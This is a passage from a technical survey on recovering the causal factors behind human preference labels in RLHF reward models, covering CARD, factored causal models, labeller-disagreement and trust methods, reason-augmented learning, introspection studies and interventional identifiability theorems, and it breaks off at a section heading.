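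Ng and colleagues assume that no such events exist, and conclude that two marker values are enough. But if the factors are continuous, a binary marker always leaves some. Combining factor values that are more common when the marker is present with others that are more common when it is absent, in the right proportions, gives an event that is equally likely in both cases. Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a result in measure theory, extends this construction to any finite number of marker values. A marker with a continuous range can exclude far more events, so Ng and colleagues' theorem is better suited to a marker like word count (treated as continuous) than to the presence of a phrase.

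The theorem also makes no use of the preference labels. The block it recovers contains everything unrelated to the marker, whether or not labellers care about it. If word count is the marker and jargon is unrelated to word count, jargon stays in the "bias-free" block. Completeness would go, because longer answers tend to be more complete. Even a gentler method that kept how complete an answer is for its length would lose the part of completeness that comes with length. The recovered block can therefore contain correlated factors and lack label-causing ones. (A second theorem replaces the marker with differences among labellers.)

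### What CARD achieved in tests

CARD first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. Some of these numbers are meant to be bias-free, and a penalty discourages dependence between them and the marker. A small reward model then learns from those bias-free numbers alone.

Ng and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data with a binary marker and 20,000 samples per marker value. They predicted the true block from the learned one, and the learned block from the true one. The average R², the share of variance explained, was 0.83, and perfect recovery would give 1. They attribute the gap to imperfect optimisation and finite samples. The events that a binary marker can't exclude may also contribute.

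They then planted sycophancy in a set of questions where the preferred response gives the correct answer. In the training data, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses when the user had suggested the correct answer, and to 20% of rejected responses when the user had suggested a wrong one. They varied these rates in the test data. The other planted bias came from shoe reviews in which positive reviews went with colour and negative ones with size. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

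| Reward model | Planted sycophancy | Planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was more robust than the alternatives. On the sycophancy test, it stayed within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the planted phrase, while the ordinary model deviated by more than 0.15 in some conditions.

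The theorem may not explain this success. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of training responses with the planted phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness is therefore correlated with the phrase in the training data. If the phrase is the marker, the theorem's definition puts correctness in the block to discard, so a representation fully independent of the marker would lose much of the information the reward model needs. CARD uses only a soft penalty, which may be why some of this information survived.

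Most of the improvement in worst-case accuracy on the shoe reviews, from 0.31 to 0.60, came from replacing the ordinary text embedding with the autoencoder's representation, rather than from discarding the biased block. In an ablation, where the team removed parts of the method, a reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's numbers, including the biased block, still reached 0.55. Discarding the block had a larger effect on a separate measure of reliance on the concept, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

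### A theorem with environments and a loss without them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* aims to separate causal from non-causal factors without anyone naming the unwanted ones. It calls its method CausalRM, a name it shares with the unrelated method for clicks and upvotes. The model converts a language model's embedding of the prompt and response into two lists of numbers, a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Five components of the training loss shape them:

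- A preference loss trains the causal part to predict the labels, and the reward depends on this part alone.
- An information penalty on the causal part discourages it from containing more than it needs.
- A similar penalty limits the non-causal part.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two parts together to reproduce the embedding.
- An adversary, a small second network, tries to predict the labels from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make it fail.

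The paper's identifiability theorem concerns data from several environments. It assumes that an invertible function produces the observed representation from causal factors z_c and non-causal factors z_nc. The reward depends only on z_c, in the same way in every environment, and the environments differ only in how they generate z_nc. The theorem adds three conditions. The first is the variability condition from CARD's theorem, with environments in place of marker values, so it has the same difficulty when there are finitely many environments. The second is that the learned causal part is independent of the environment. The third is that z_c is a minimal sufficient statistic for the reward and the learned causal part is also sufficient. Sufficient means that it contains everything needed to predict the reward, and minimal means that it can't be compressed further without losing some of that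 information.

Under these conditions, the learned part is an invertible function of z_c. The first half of the proof follows CARD's and shows that the learned part can't depend on z_nc, so it must be a function of z_c. If this function gave two different values of z_c the same output, the learned part would be a compressed version of z_c that still predicted the reward, which contradicts minimality.

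The training procedure doesn't enforce the most important of these conditions.

| The theorem's assumption | The training procedure |
|---|---|
| Several environments that change only the non-causal factors | One set of comparisons per task, with no environment label in the loss |
| A learned causal part independent of the environment | No term in the loss |
| A learned causal part sufficient to predict the reward | The preference loss encourages this |
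| Causal factors that can't be compressed further | The information penalty favours a compact learned part, but the assumption concerns the true factors |

The theorem therefore doesn't show that the trained model has recovered the causal factors. The adversary doesn't correspond to any condition in the theorem, which places no requirement on the learned non-causal part. The paper acknowledges that recovering causal mechanisms from observational preferences is still an open problem in general, and suggests using markers and controlled changes across environments to get stronger guarantees.

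Even with the right data, the minimality condition limits what we could learn from the theorem. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus half of completeness, plus noise. The weighted sum of accuracy and completeness is enough to predict the reward, so the two as separate numbers are not minimal. The theorem applies to this sum and would recover it in unknown units, without showing which factors produced it.

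Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish methods that require a representation to have the same distribution in every environment from those that require the label to depend on it in the same way in every environment. CARD and the factored model's theorem use the first requirement, while Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction uses the second. If one environment's source models are more accurate than another's, accuracy violates the first requirement but can satisfy the second. An analyst who used the first would discard accuracy as environment-specific, even if it were the only thing labellers cared about.

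The model performs well on benchmarks, whatever the reason. "Other sources" in the table means datasets that differ from the training data. The first two rows and the last give the share of comparisons in which the model scored the preferred response higher. The third row gives the accuracy of final answers from language models trained against each reward model.

| Test | Standard: same source | Factored: same source | Standard: other sources | Factored: other sources |
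|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics comparisons | 67.9% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue comparisons | 70.6% | 72.3% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers after RLHF | 67.8% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Dialogue with a planted prefix | 59.2% | 70.6% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The factored model did slightly worse than the standard one on three of the individual comparison datasets, but its scores varied less with length than those of two methods designed to remove length bias. The standard deviation of its average score across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for those methods. These results are evidence of robustness. A separate test edits final answers to check whether the model responds to correctness. High accuracy on other sources doesn't identify the factors that cause the labels, because a correlated factor can still predict the labels there.

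### Does the adversary move length into the causal part?

In theory, the adversary could push length, a factor correlated with the label, into the causal part, where the reward can use it. Length predicts the label in most datasets, so the adversary penalises any trace of it in the non-causal part. The two parts together must reproduce the embedding, so the causal part has to hold the information about length.

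This argument is only partly right when L = Q + n. The model could store quality in the causal part and n, the length not explained by quality, in the non-causal part. The adversary doesn't penalize this split because n doesn't predict the label, and the model can still recover length as Q + n. The model needs to move only the part of length that predicts the label into the causal part, and here that part is quality.

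The worry is more serious when the model measures quality imperfectly. Length then carries information about quality that is missing from the model's estimate, as in the example with the noisy judge. The preference loss favours putting length in the causal part, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part, where it belongs.

Removing the adversary made the scores more sensitive to length. The standard deviation across length groups rose from 0.03 to 0.13, nearly the 0.14 of a model with no division into parts. Accuracy on mathematics comparisons also fell, by 3.1 points on the same source and 4.1 points on other sources. This suggests that the adversary was not mainly pushing length into the causal part, because removing it should then have made the scores less sensitive to length.

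One possible explanation is that the model doesn't have to keep information about length anywhere. It reconstructs the embedding rather than the text, and training also changes the embedding, so the adversary may cause the model to drop some label-predicting information altogether. The length test also has limits. It uses only preferred responses, and because it averages the scores within each group, it would miss effects of length that cancel within a group.

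The planted prefix is a stricter test because the correct answer is known. In the dialogue training data, the team added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. People had already chosen, so the phrase can't have caused their labels. But when only one response in a training pair has the phrase, that response is the preferred one 94% of the time. A model that predicted these labels as well as possible would rely heavily on the phrase, and this dataset alone can't show whether labellers actually liked it.

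On test data with the phrase, the factored model lost only 1.7 points on the same source, while the standard model lost 11.4. Without the adversary, the factored model's accuracy on this data fell from 70.6% to 67.3%, and without either information penalty it fell to 46.0%. Its resistance therefore seems to come from the limits that training places on its representation rather than from evidence in the data about what caused the labels. These limits might suppress even a phrase that labellers actually liked. The test is also fairly mild. The team added the phrase to test responses with a probability of 30%. If they did so independently for each response, the phrase appears only in the rejected response in 21% of pairs.

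### Choosing environments and checking the labelling

Invariant causal prediction supports the clearest causal claim of the methods in this section, but it needs suitable environments. Source models are a natural choice because they change the responses without directly affecting how labellers judge them. Giving the source models different instructions could serve the same purpose. An analyst with a single dataset can also create environments by splitting it. According to Peters and colleagues, the guarantee still holds if the label doesn't influence the variable used for the split, for example because that variable was fixed earlier.

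This rules out splitting comparisons by the labeller's confidence, the level of agreement among several labellers, or whether the user continued the conversation after choosing, because each may depend on the choice itself. Topic comes before the label, but it can change how much people value length. If the analyst treats medical questions and creative writing as two environments, a feature that matters in both can fail the test because its weight differs. It would be better to treat topic as one of the features, or to compare source models within each topic.

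Labeller pools are a riskier source of environments, since they may change the relation that has to stay fixed. Suppose that labellers in setting A care only about quality, while those in setting B like length as much as quality, so that the reward difference is Q in A and Q + L in B. The slope on length alone is then 0.5 in both settings, because in B quality contributes −0.5 and length contributes 1. The remaining variation is also the same, and the longer response wins 62% of the time in both. Length alone therefore looks invariant, although it has no effect on the labels in A, while quality fails the test. Invariant causal prediction would return nothing, because the empty subset also passes, but a method that accepts any stable predictor could choose length.

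Developers can reduce this risk by giving the same people comparisons from every environment, in random order, with the same instructions and interface. If the environments need different labellers or dates, developers can include a set of identical comparisons in each one. Since the responses are the same, a difference in win rates on these comparisons beyond sampling error shows that the labelling changed. With about 1,600 independent judgements per environment, a difference of five percentage points near a 50% win rate has an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% significance level. The shared set should include pairs that set factors against each other, such as a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, because two groups with very different tastes can produce the same labels if every pair has an obvious winner.

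If the labelling changed in only a few environments, the others may still be usable. Peters and colleagues describe a version of the test that allows for changes in up to V environments, even when we don't know which ones changed. A subset of features passes if its relation to the outcome is the same in all but V environments. This weakens the test, because wrong subsets also pass more easily.

The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the data. Using more environments can rule out more subsets of factors, but it leaves fewer comparisons in each environment, so real differences may go undetected. In invariant causal prediction, undetected differences let more subsets pass the test, which shortens the list of causes. A method that keeps every factor that looks stable will instead keep some that are only correlated with the labels.

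## Using disagreement among labellers and their stated reasons

Labellers with different tastes can spoil a comparison between environments, but their differences are also informative. If one person rewards accuracy and length and another rewards accuracy and flattery, an analyst who knows which labels each person gave may be able to work out that both reward accuracy. Pooling the labels would hide this. Labellers can also say why they chose a response, which would point to the cause directly if they know their own reasons.

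### Factors that every labeller uses

Ng and colleagues prove a second theorem for cases in which nobody has a bias marker. It relies on several labellers who each respond to only some of the factors. Labeller k gives a text the numerical reward

R_k = w_k·z + noise,

where z is the list of factors and w_k is the labeller's list of weights, with zeros for the factors that this person ignores. Under the theorem's conditions, the factors that every labeller uses are identifiable as a block.

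In the paper's example, labeller 1 uses factors 1 to 4 and labeller 2 uses factors 3 to 5. If the five factors are length, formatting, accuracy, completeness and flattery, in that order, then both labellers use accuracy and completeness, so these two factors form the block to recover.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The distribution of a labeller's rewards for a text determines the underlying value w_k·z. Ordinary normal noise satisfies this.
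- The texts vary enough that no factor is always a fixed weighted sum of the others.
- There are at least as many labellers with linearly independent weights as there are factors. Independent means that nobody's weights are a weighted sum of other people's.
- Among labellers who use the same factors, the weights vary so freely that no exact relation between them, such as equal weights on accuracy and flattery, has a positive probability.

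The first three conditions ensure that each learned factor is a weighted sum of the true ones. The zeros in the weights then rule out most of the remaining mixtures. Suppose a learned factor u = accuracy + flattery replaces accuracy. Labeller 1 ignores flattery, so their reward now depends on u minus flattery and takes five factors to describe instead of four. The proof excludes this mixture because it allows only descriptions in which no labeller uses more factors than they really do and the shared block is no larger than the true one. This assumes that the analyst knows those numbers. If labeller 2 happened to weight accuracy and flattery equally, their reward would take one fewer factor to describe using u, and the mixture would be as simple overall as the true description. The fourth condition rules out such coincidences.

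Two labellers can't satisfy these conditions, because five factors require at least five independent lists of weights. A program could define one factor as "whatever labeller 1 likes" and another as "whatever labeller 2 likes". Each labeller would use one factor and they would share none. This explanation would fit the data perfectly and be simpler than the true one.

The example works if 1 and 2 are groups of people. Suppose we know who is in each group, and we have four people in group 1 and three in group 2, with independent weights within each group. Any weighted sum of group 1's rewards involves only factors 1 to 4, and any weighted sum of group 2's rewards involves only factors 3 to 5. A score that can be built from each group's rewards separately must therefore consist of accuracy and completeness alone. With unlimited ratings from each person, seven people are enough. If nobody knows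 the groups, the method has to infer them from the sparsity of the weights, which takes more people. Strictly, no finite number of people meets the fourth condition, because any list of two or more weights satisfies some exact relation.

The idea comes from multi-task learning, where one model learns several prediction tasks at once. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that infinitely many tasks can identify every factor, up to scaling and reordering, if each task depends on only some of the factors. For each factor, the tasks that don't use it must also between them use all the others. A factor that every task uses can't meet this condition, because no task leaves it out. Ng and colleagues treat each labeller as a task and drop the condition, so they recover the shared factors only as a block.

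Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on images of simple 3D scenes with computer-generated numerical labels. It recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated, while a method based on independent component analysis did much worse. They did not resolve how to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty, since a wrong representation can predict held-out labels just as well as the right one. Ng and colleagues used a known bias marker in all their experiments, so they have not tested the version that relies on several labellers.

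### Comparisons in place of ratings

The theorem uses numerical rewards from each labeller, but most preference data contain only choices. Much of the argument still applies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that labeller k picks y over y′ are w_k·(z − z′), so the log-odds replace the reward, and the differences between the responses' factors replace the factors themselves. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem already allows class labels, and a comparison is a two-class label. The undetermined constant for each prompt does not affect the argument. Differences in how consistent labellers are don't affect it either, because doubling all of a person's weights does not change which weights are zero.

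However, the conditions are harder to meet. The factors must now vary separately within pairs, so if accuracy and length always differ by the same amount, adding labellers doesn't help. The noise must also follow the assumed formula, because otherwise the log-odds are not a weighted sum of the factors. The dataset must also record who gave each label and include many labels from each person. A label averaged from several people's judgements, like those in HelpSteer3-Preference, doesn't show which response each person preferred.

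### Shared biases and neglected values

The factors that all labellers use may not be the ones a developer wants. Ng and colleagues add a corollary that the shared block contains exactly the wanted factors if we also assume that every labeller uses every wanted factor and that they have no unwanted factor in common. Under the theorem, the shared block excludes a factor that nobody responds to, even if it is correlated with the label. But it includes a bias that everyone has along with the values they share, and it omits a value that even one person ignores.

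Suppose all labellers reward length, 95% reward accuracy and 60% reward flattery. The table shows the chance that each factor is in the shared block when an analyst picks labellers at random.

| Number of labellers | Length | Accuracy | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 36% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 8% | Under 0.001% |

With ten labellers, flattery is almost certain to drop out of the block, but there is a 40% chance that accuracy does too. With fifty, the block will probably contain length and not accuracy. The theorem requires many labellers to recover the block, but each added labeller increases the chance of losing a wanted factor. A labeller who barely cares about length still counts as using it, because the size of the weights doesn't matter. An analyst could instead keep the factors that most labellers use. This would probably keep accuracy, but it would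 also keep length, and the theorem doesn't cover that rule.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a labeller

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use comparisons alone and don't try to recover factors. They assume a single reward R for everyone and give each labeller a trust value α_k:

P(labeller k picks y over y′) = σ(α_k·(R(y) − R(y′))).

A labeller with a positive α_k tends to choose the option with the higher reward, one with a value near zero gives uninformative labels, and one with a negative value tends to choose the worse option. The method learns R and these trust values together, and reverses the labels of anyone with negative trust.

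Their identifiability theorem requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the responses. It also requires a chain that connects all the labellers with non-zero trust, where each labeller and the next have both judged at least one pair of responses with different rewards. The data then determine the reward up to R′ = aR + b, with trust values α′_k = α_k/a. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the scale but not the sign, so a can still be 1 or −1.

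Reversing the sign of every trust value reverses the meaning of the reward. Suppose three labellers prefer accurate answers and one prefers inaccurate ones. We can say that the reward is accuracy and the trust values are 1, 1, 1 and −1, or that the reward is inaccuracy and the values are −1, −1, −1 and 1. Both descriptions give every choice the same probability, so collecting more comparisons can't show which is right.

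Hosseini and colleagues determine the sign of the reward by assuming that reliable labellers outnumber those who reverse it. Training starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in every labeller, so the first update follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable labellers and one reversed, this always gave the correct sign, compared with 36% of runs that started from a large random reward. With one reliable labeller and three reversed, it never did. When they simulated every mix of ten reliable, random and reversed labellers, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time if reliable labellers outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time if the two groups were equal in number.

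The method also helped in simulated robot control. On one task where one of the four labellers gave reversed preferences, robots trained with the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while those trained by weighting all labellers equally almost never did. The labellers in these tests judged separate pairs, so the theorem doesn't apply, and only the shared reward network linked their labels.

A single trust value can misrepresent people who value different factors. Suppose most labellers reward accuracy plus length, and one rewards accuracy minus length. If the accuracy and length gaps are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, that labeller's choices are unrelated to the majority's reward. The method would assign them a trust near zero, although they care about accuracy as much as the others do. Someone who rewards accuracy minus twice the length would get negative trust,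 and the method would treat their labels as evidence for inaccurate answers. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view.

### Turning a reason into a direction

Some datasets, such as HelpSteer3, include annotators' written reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method for training reward models on reasons. It was designed for robots, so the two "responses" in a comparison are short stretches of movement.

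1. A trainable network turns each response into a vector φ. A language model with fixed weights turns a description of the task into a vector θ, and the reward is φ·θ.
2. The same language model turns the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ.
3. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder: φ_∥ = (φ·ψ/‖ψ‖²)ψ and φ_⊥ = φ − φ_∥. The reward splits in the same way, into r_∥ = φ_∥·θ and r_⊥ = φ_⊥·θ.
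4. Training makes r_∥ predict the choice by itself through the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. A consistency term limits how much of the choice the remainder can explain. The strict version penalises any difference in r_⊥ between the two responses. The looser version requires only that r_∥ favour the chosen response by more than r_⊥ does, and it also trains the total reward to predict the choice.
6. A last term discourages r_∥ from exceeding a set share of the reward.

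For example, let φ have two dimensions, with ψ along the first, and let θ = (1, 1). Suppose the chosen response is at (3, 1) and the other is at (1, 2). The components along ψ contribute 3 and 1 to the rewards, so r_∥ gives the observed choice a probability of 88%. The remainders contribute 1 and 2, so the strict version adds a penalty of (1 − 2)² = 1. After training, the model scores new responses with the full reward φ·θ, which doesn't require stated reasons.

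In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up or place the larger of two cubes. In the 1,000 training comparisons for each task, the larger cube was always red for picking and always blue for placing. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the movement that handled the larger cube.

| Reward model | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
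|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, reasons as an extra prediction target | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |
| Strict version, half of the reasons | 77% | 95% |
| Strict version, a quarter of the reasons | 78% | 94% |

The strict version kept most of its advantage when three-quarters of the reasons were missing. Hwang and colleagues compare its 78% with the 54% of a model trained on one task, but a model trained on both tasks, which scored 60%, is a fairer baseline. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy on picking from 82% to 87%, so the method doesn't depend on one particular wording.

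The consistency term seems to matter more than the reason alone. Removing the term lowered average accuracy with swapped colours from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% average for the two-task model without reasons.

The design of the tests also limits what we can learn from them about confounded data. Within the picking task, the network could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still predict every choice. The placing task discourages this because it pairs the same reason with a blue cube. The two tasks therefore act as environments linked by the shared reason. All the tests with misleading colours combined tasks with opposite correlations. If accurate answers are always longer in a chatbot dataset, adding "because it is more accurate" to every label doesn't provide that contrast. It would help only if the network already represented accuracy separately from length.

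A program wrote the reasons, and each one was a true cause of the label. In a second set of tasks, the reward had several components, and the program usually named one that contributed a lot to the difference between the two movements. With background colour as the misleading cue, the looser version scored 79% and 90% on two tasks after the colours were swapped. The strict version scored 71% and 76%, and a model without reasons scored 37% and 23%.

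The looser version is probably better for chatbot responses, which people often prefer for more than one reason. If a labeller likes an answer for its accuracy and completeness but mentions only accuracy, the strict version penalises the reward model for giving weight to completeness.

### Whether people know their reasons

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reasons people give are reliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices. In one of their experiments, which Wu recounts, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences between the stockings, and none mentioned position.

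Wu's experiment swapped chatbot responses after participants had chosen between them, and most swaps went unnoticed. In 21% of swaps, participants justified their choice with content from the response they had rejected, and in 34.5% with content from the one they had chosen. Another 35.5% of justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either. Language models did most of this sorting. One participant had chosen an answer about Venus and then praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", though it called Lucifer a planet. The results suggest that people sometimes find their reasons in whatever text is in front of them. But annotators normally explain a response that they did choose, so the 21% is not an estimate of how often ordinary reasons are false.

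False reasons can be worse than no reasons. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally accurate answers and then write "more accurate". ReCouPLe fits these choices using the direction for accuracy, but only length can explain them, so the model learns to reward length as if it were accuracy. Collecting more reasons of this kind would strengthen the error.

A reason can be sincere and roughly correct without revealing the bias. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that the position of the stockings may have made one pair look brighter or feel softer to some people. Someone who said "brighter" would then have given their real reason, but it would have rested on a false impression. Length could have a similar effect if a long answer seems more thorough than it is. The labeller would truthfully write "more thorough", and a model trained on that reason could still reward length.

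More recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding people who had relied on a single attribute lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a person's choices judged the weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that people weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

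These correlations are at or above the 0.40 to 0.70 range that *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives as typical of earlier studies. Morris and colleagues argue that older work underestimated people because it assumed everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants chose that way, while the rest used shortcuts.

The two lines of evidence are compatible because they concern different influences. Morris and colleagues showed participants the attributes and asked about each one, whereas the people comparing stockings were asked about position only after they had explained their choice. Labellers may therefore be able to report how they weighed accuracy against completeness, but miss the effect of length or of which response came first. A summary of weights after 100 choices may also be more reliable than a reason for a single choice.

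### Asking better questions

Developers can ask labellers what they noticed as well as why they chose a response. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports of causes but thought people know what they are attending to. A labeller can say which claims they checked, whether they finished both responses and whether they saw an error. If hardly anyone noticed a factual error, accuracy on that point probably didn't drive the label.

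Developers can also adapt Morris and colleagues' design by giving each labeller a list of factors that includes length and formatting, collecting about a hundred comparisons in which the factors vary separately, and then asking how much weight the labeller gave each factor. If the stated weights closely match those estimated from the labeller's choices, developers would have a reason to trust that person's reports about those factors. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. This prevents them from inventing criteria to fit the choice, but it may also change the choice.

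Comparisons in which the factors conflict are the most useful for checking a stated reason. If a labeller picks the longer, less accurate response and writes "more accurate", they either misjudged the accuracy or misreported why they chose it. Asking which claims they checked can help distinguish the two.

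## Intervening on the factors

Labellers' disagreements and stated reasons are indirect evidence of what caused a choice. A more direct test is to change a factor and see whether people choose differently. Some researchers use such interventions to discover factors that nobody has named, and have proved how many interventions this takes. Others name a few factors in advance, randomise them and let people choose. This second approach is much easier to use with preference labels.

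### Discovering unknown factors

Infinitely many sets of factors fit texts from a single source. Interventions can rule out the wrong sets, because changing one true factor usually looks like a change to several factors in a wrong set.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study the simplest case, where each factor is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. Each observed variable, such as a number in a text's embedding, is a weighted sum of the factors. They prove that ordinary data plus one hard intervention (they call it "perfect") on each factor are enough to recover the causal graph and every factor, up to scaling and reordering. In the worst case, recovery is impossible if even one of these interventions is missing.

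Suppose that accurate answers need more words. Let a be accuracy and l = a + n be length, where n is independent noise. The analyst has a batch of ordinary responses and a second batch in which an intervention made accuracy more variable, but has no intervention on length. One description uses a and l as the factors. Another uses a and n, where n is the length beyond what accuracy requires. Both give every text the same probability in both batches, but accuracy affects the other factor only in the first description. If the reward is l, length is the only direct cause of the labels in the first description, while accuracy and excess length are both direct causes in the second.

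Drawing each response's length at random, regardless of its accuracy, rules out the rival description. In this third batch l is independent of a, so n = l − a depends on a. The rival description would therefore need an intervention that makes one factor depend on another, but a hard intervention can only remove such a dependence. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example with the same structure and show that the problem arises with any number of factors.

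Text is not a linear mixture of its factors, so the theorem in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* is more relevant. It allows any smooth, invertible map from factors to text and any causal relations among the factors, but it requires two different hard interventions on each factor. The analyst must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same factor, but not which factor it is.

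The proof's main idea is to compare the two datasets in a pair. Suppose both come from interventions on length. On a standardised scale, length is normally distributed in both with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

1. For each text, divide its probability density in the second dataset by its density in the first. All the other factors depend on their causes in the same way in both datasets, so their contributions cancel. The ratio is e^(l − 1/2), which depends on length alone.
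2. Take any rival set of factors that fits the data and meets the same assumptions. It must also explain the difference between the two datasets by two interventions on a single factor, u. By the same reasoning, the ratio depends on u alone.
3. The ratio is a property of the texts, so both descriptions must agree on it. It always rises with length, so anyone who knows u can work out the length.
4. The rival factor u is therefore length in different units. Repeating the argument with a pair of datasets for each factor recovers them all.

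An analyst could estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell which dataset a text came from. With equal numbers of texts in each, an ideal classifier's log-odds would be l − 1/2, so the classifier would measure length.

With only two factors, ordinary data and one hard intervention on each factor are enough to identify them, if a technical condition rules out coincidences. In simulations of this case, a model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted held-out data best, and only that model recovered the factors.

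*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) shows that the analyst doesn't need to know which datasets form a pair if ordinary data are also available. The paper also lists an intermediate result, in which the map from factors to text can be arbitrary and one hard intervention per factor is enough if the factors are linearly related with normal noise.

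Soft interventions can leave accuracy mixed into the factor recovered as "length", because the density ratio can depend on both accuracy and length. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that this ambiguity remains even though soft interventions can come arbitrarily close to hard ones. In their linear setting, d environments are enough for d factors if the environments differ in enough ways, even when every factor's causal mechanism changes at once. If each environment softly intervenes on only one factor, the number of environments needed in the worst case grows with the square of d.

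These results all require at least as many environments as factors. Lee and colleagues need fewer because they intervene on several factors at once. For any two factors, the first must be intervened on in some environment where the second is not, and vice versa. Six environments are enough for 20 factors, because there are 20 ways to choose three of the six, so each factor can have interventions in a different set of three. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

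Using fewer datasets requires a linear model and interventions that remove all random variation in their targets, for example by giving every response the same length. It also requires two versions of each environment, with different noise levels. Counting both versions and the ordinary data, 20 factors take 14 datasets, compared with 21 under single-factor interventions. For 100 factors, the numbers are 20 and 101. Lee and colleagues also prove error bounds for finite samples.

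| Result | Data | Main assumptions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues, hard interventions | Ordinary data and one intervention per factor | Linear causal relations and linear map to text | Graph, and each factor up to scaling and reordering |
| Squires and colleagues, soft interventions | Ordinary data and one intervention per factor | Same | Only which factors directly or indirectly influence which |
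| *Nonparametric Identifiability* | Two hard interventions per factor, in known pairs | Smooth invertible map to text | Graph, and each factor up to an invertible function and reordering |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Ordinary data and two hard interventions per factor, in unknown pairs | Smooth invertible map to text | Same |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | At least as many varied environments as factors | Linear, with noise that is mostly not normal | Graph, and each factor possibly mixed with some of its causes |
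| Lee and colleagues | Ordinary data and a logarithmic number of environments, each fixing several factors | Linear, with two noise levels | Graph, targets, and each factor up to scaling and reordering |

### Do preference data meet the conditions?

None of these theorems uses preference labels. They recover factors from the texts, so the analyst must still estimate how each factor affects the labels, which requires overlap and unconfounded assignment.

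The invertible map is a demanding assumption because it means that two different texts can't have the same values on every factor. The choice of examples, the order of the points and the wording therefore all have to count as factors, and an analyst who cares only about accuracy and length would still need interventions on the others. According to *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024), if a linear model has more factors than observed variables, one hard intervention per factor is not enough to recover it from the variances and correlations of the data, and the analyst also needs factors that are not normally distributed.

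The obvious way to intervene on a response is to change the source model's prompt, for example by asking for a shorter answer. Such a request is usually a soft intervention and will probably affect more than one factor. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in a cautious and uncertain way. The share of responses that annotators marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter. Asking for simpler language also made answers seem less assertive.

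An intervention on one factor can change others without violating the theorems' assumptions. If completeness depends on length, for example, an intervention on length will change completeness too. But the way completeness depends on length must stay the same. If answers written under a request for brevity are less complete than ordinary answers of the same length, the request has also intervened on completeness.

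Suppose length (l) and completeness (c) are independent, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the request lowers length by 1 and completeness by 0.5. The log of the density ratio is then −l − 0.5c plus a constant, so the analyst recovers a blend of the two factors. A request that shifts both factors twice as far gives the same blend. The two requests would therefore look like a proper pair of interventions on a single factor, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the texts.

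Sample size may be less of an obstacle. Squires and colleagues used 2,500 to 250,000 samples in simulations with five factors, and 1 million to 100 million in a more realistic test based on gene data. Collecting 100 million preference labels would be impractical, but this step needs only texts, which source models can produce cheaply.

Jin and Syrgkanis raise a more basic objection, that it is unclear how anyone could intervene on a single factor without already knowing what the factors are. Some interventions on text are clean, such as a program that adds or removes bold type at random, whatever the answer says. But whoever wrote the program already knows the factor and its value in every response, so they don't need a theorem to recover it.

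### A 2 by 2 experiment

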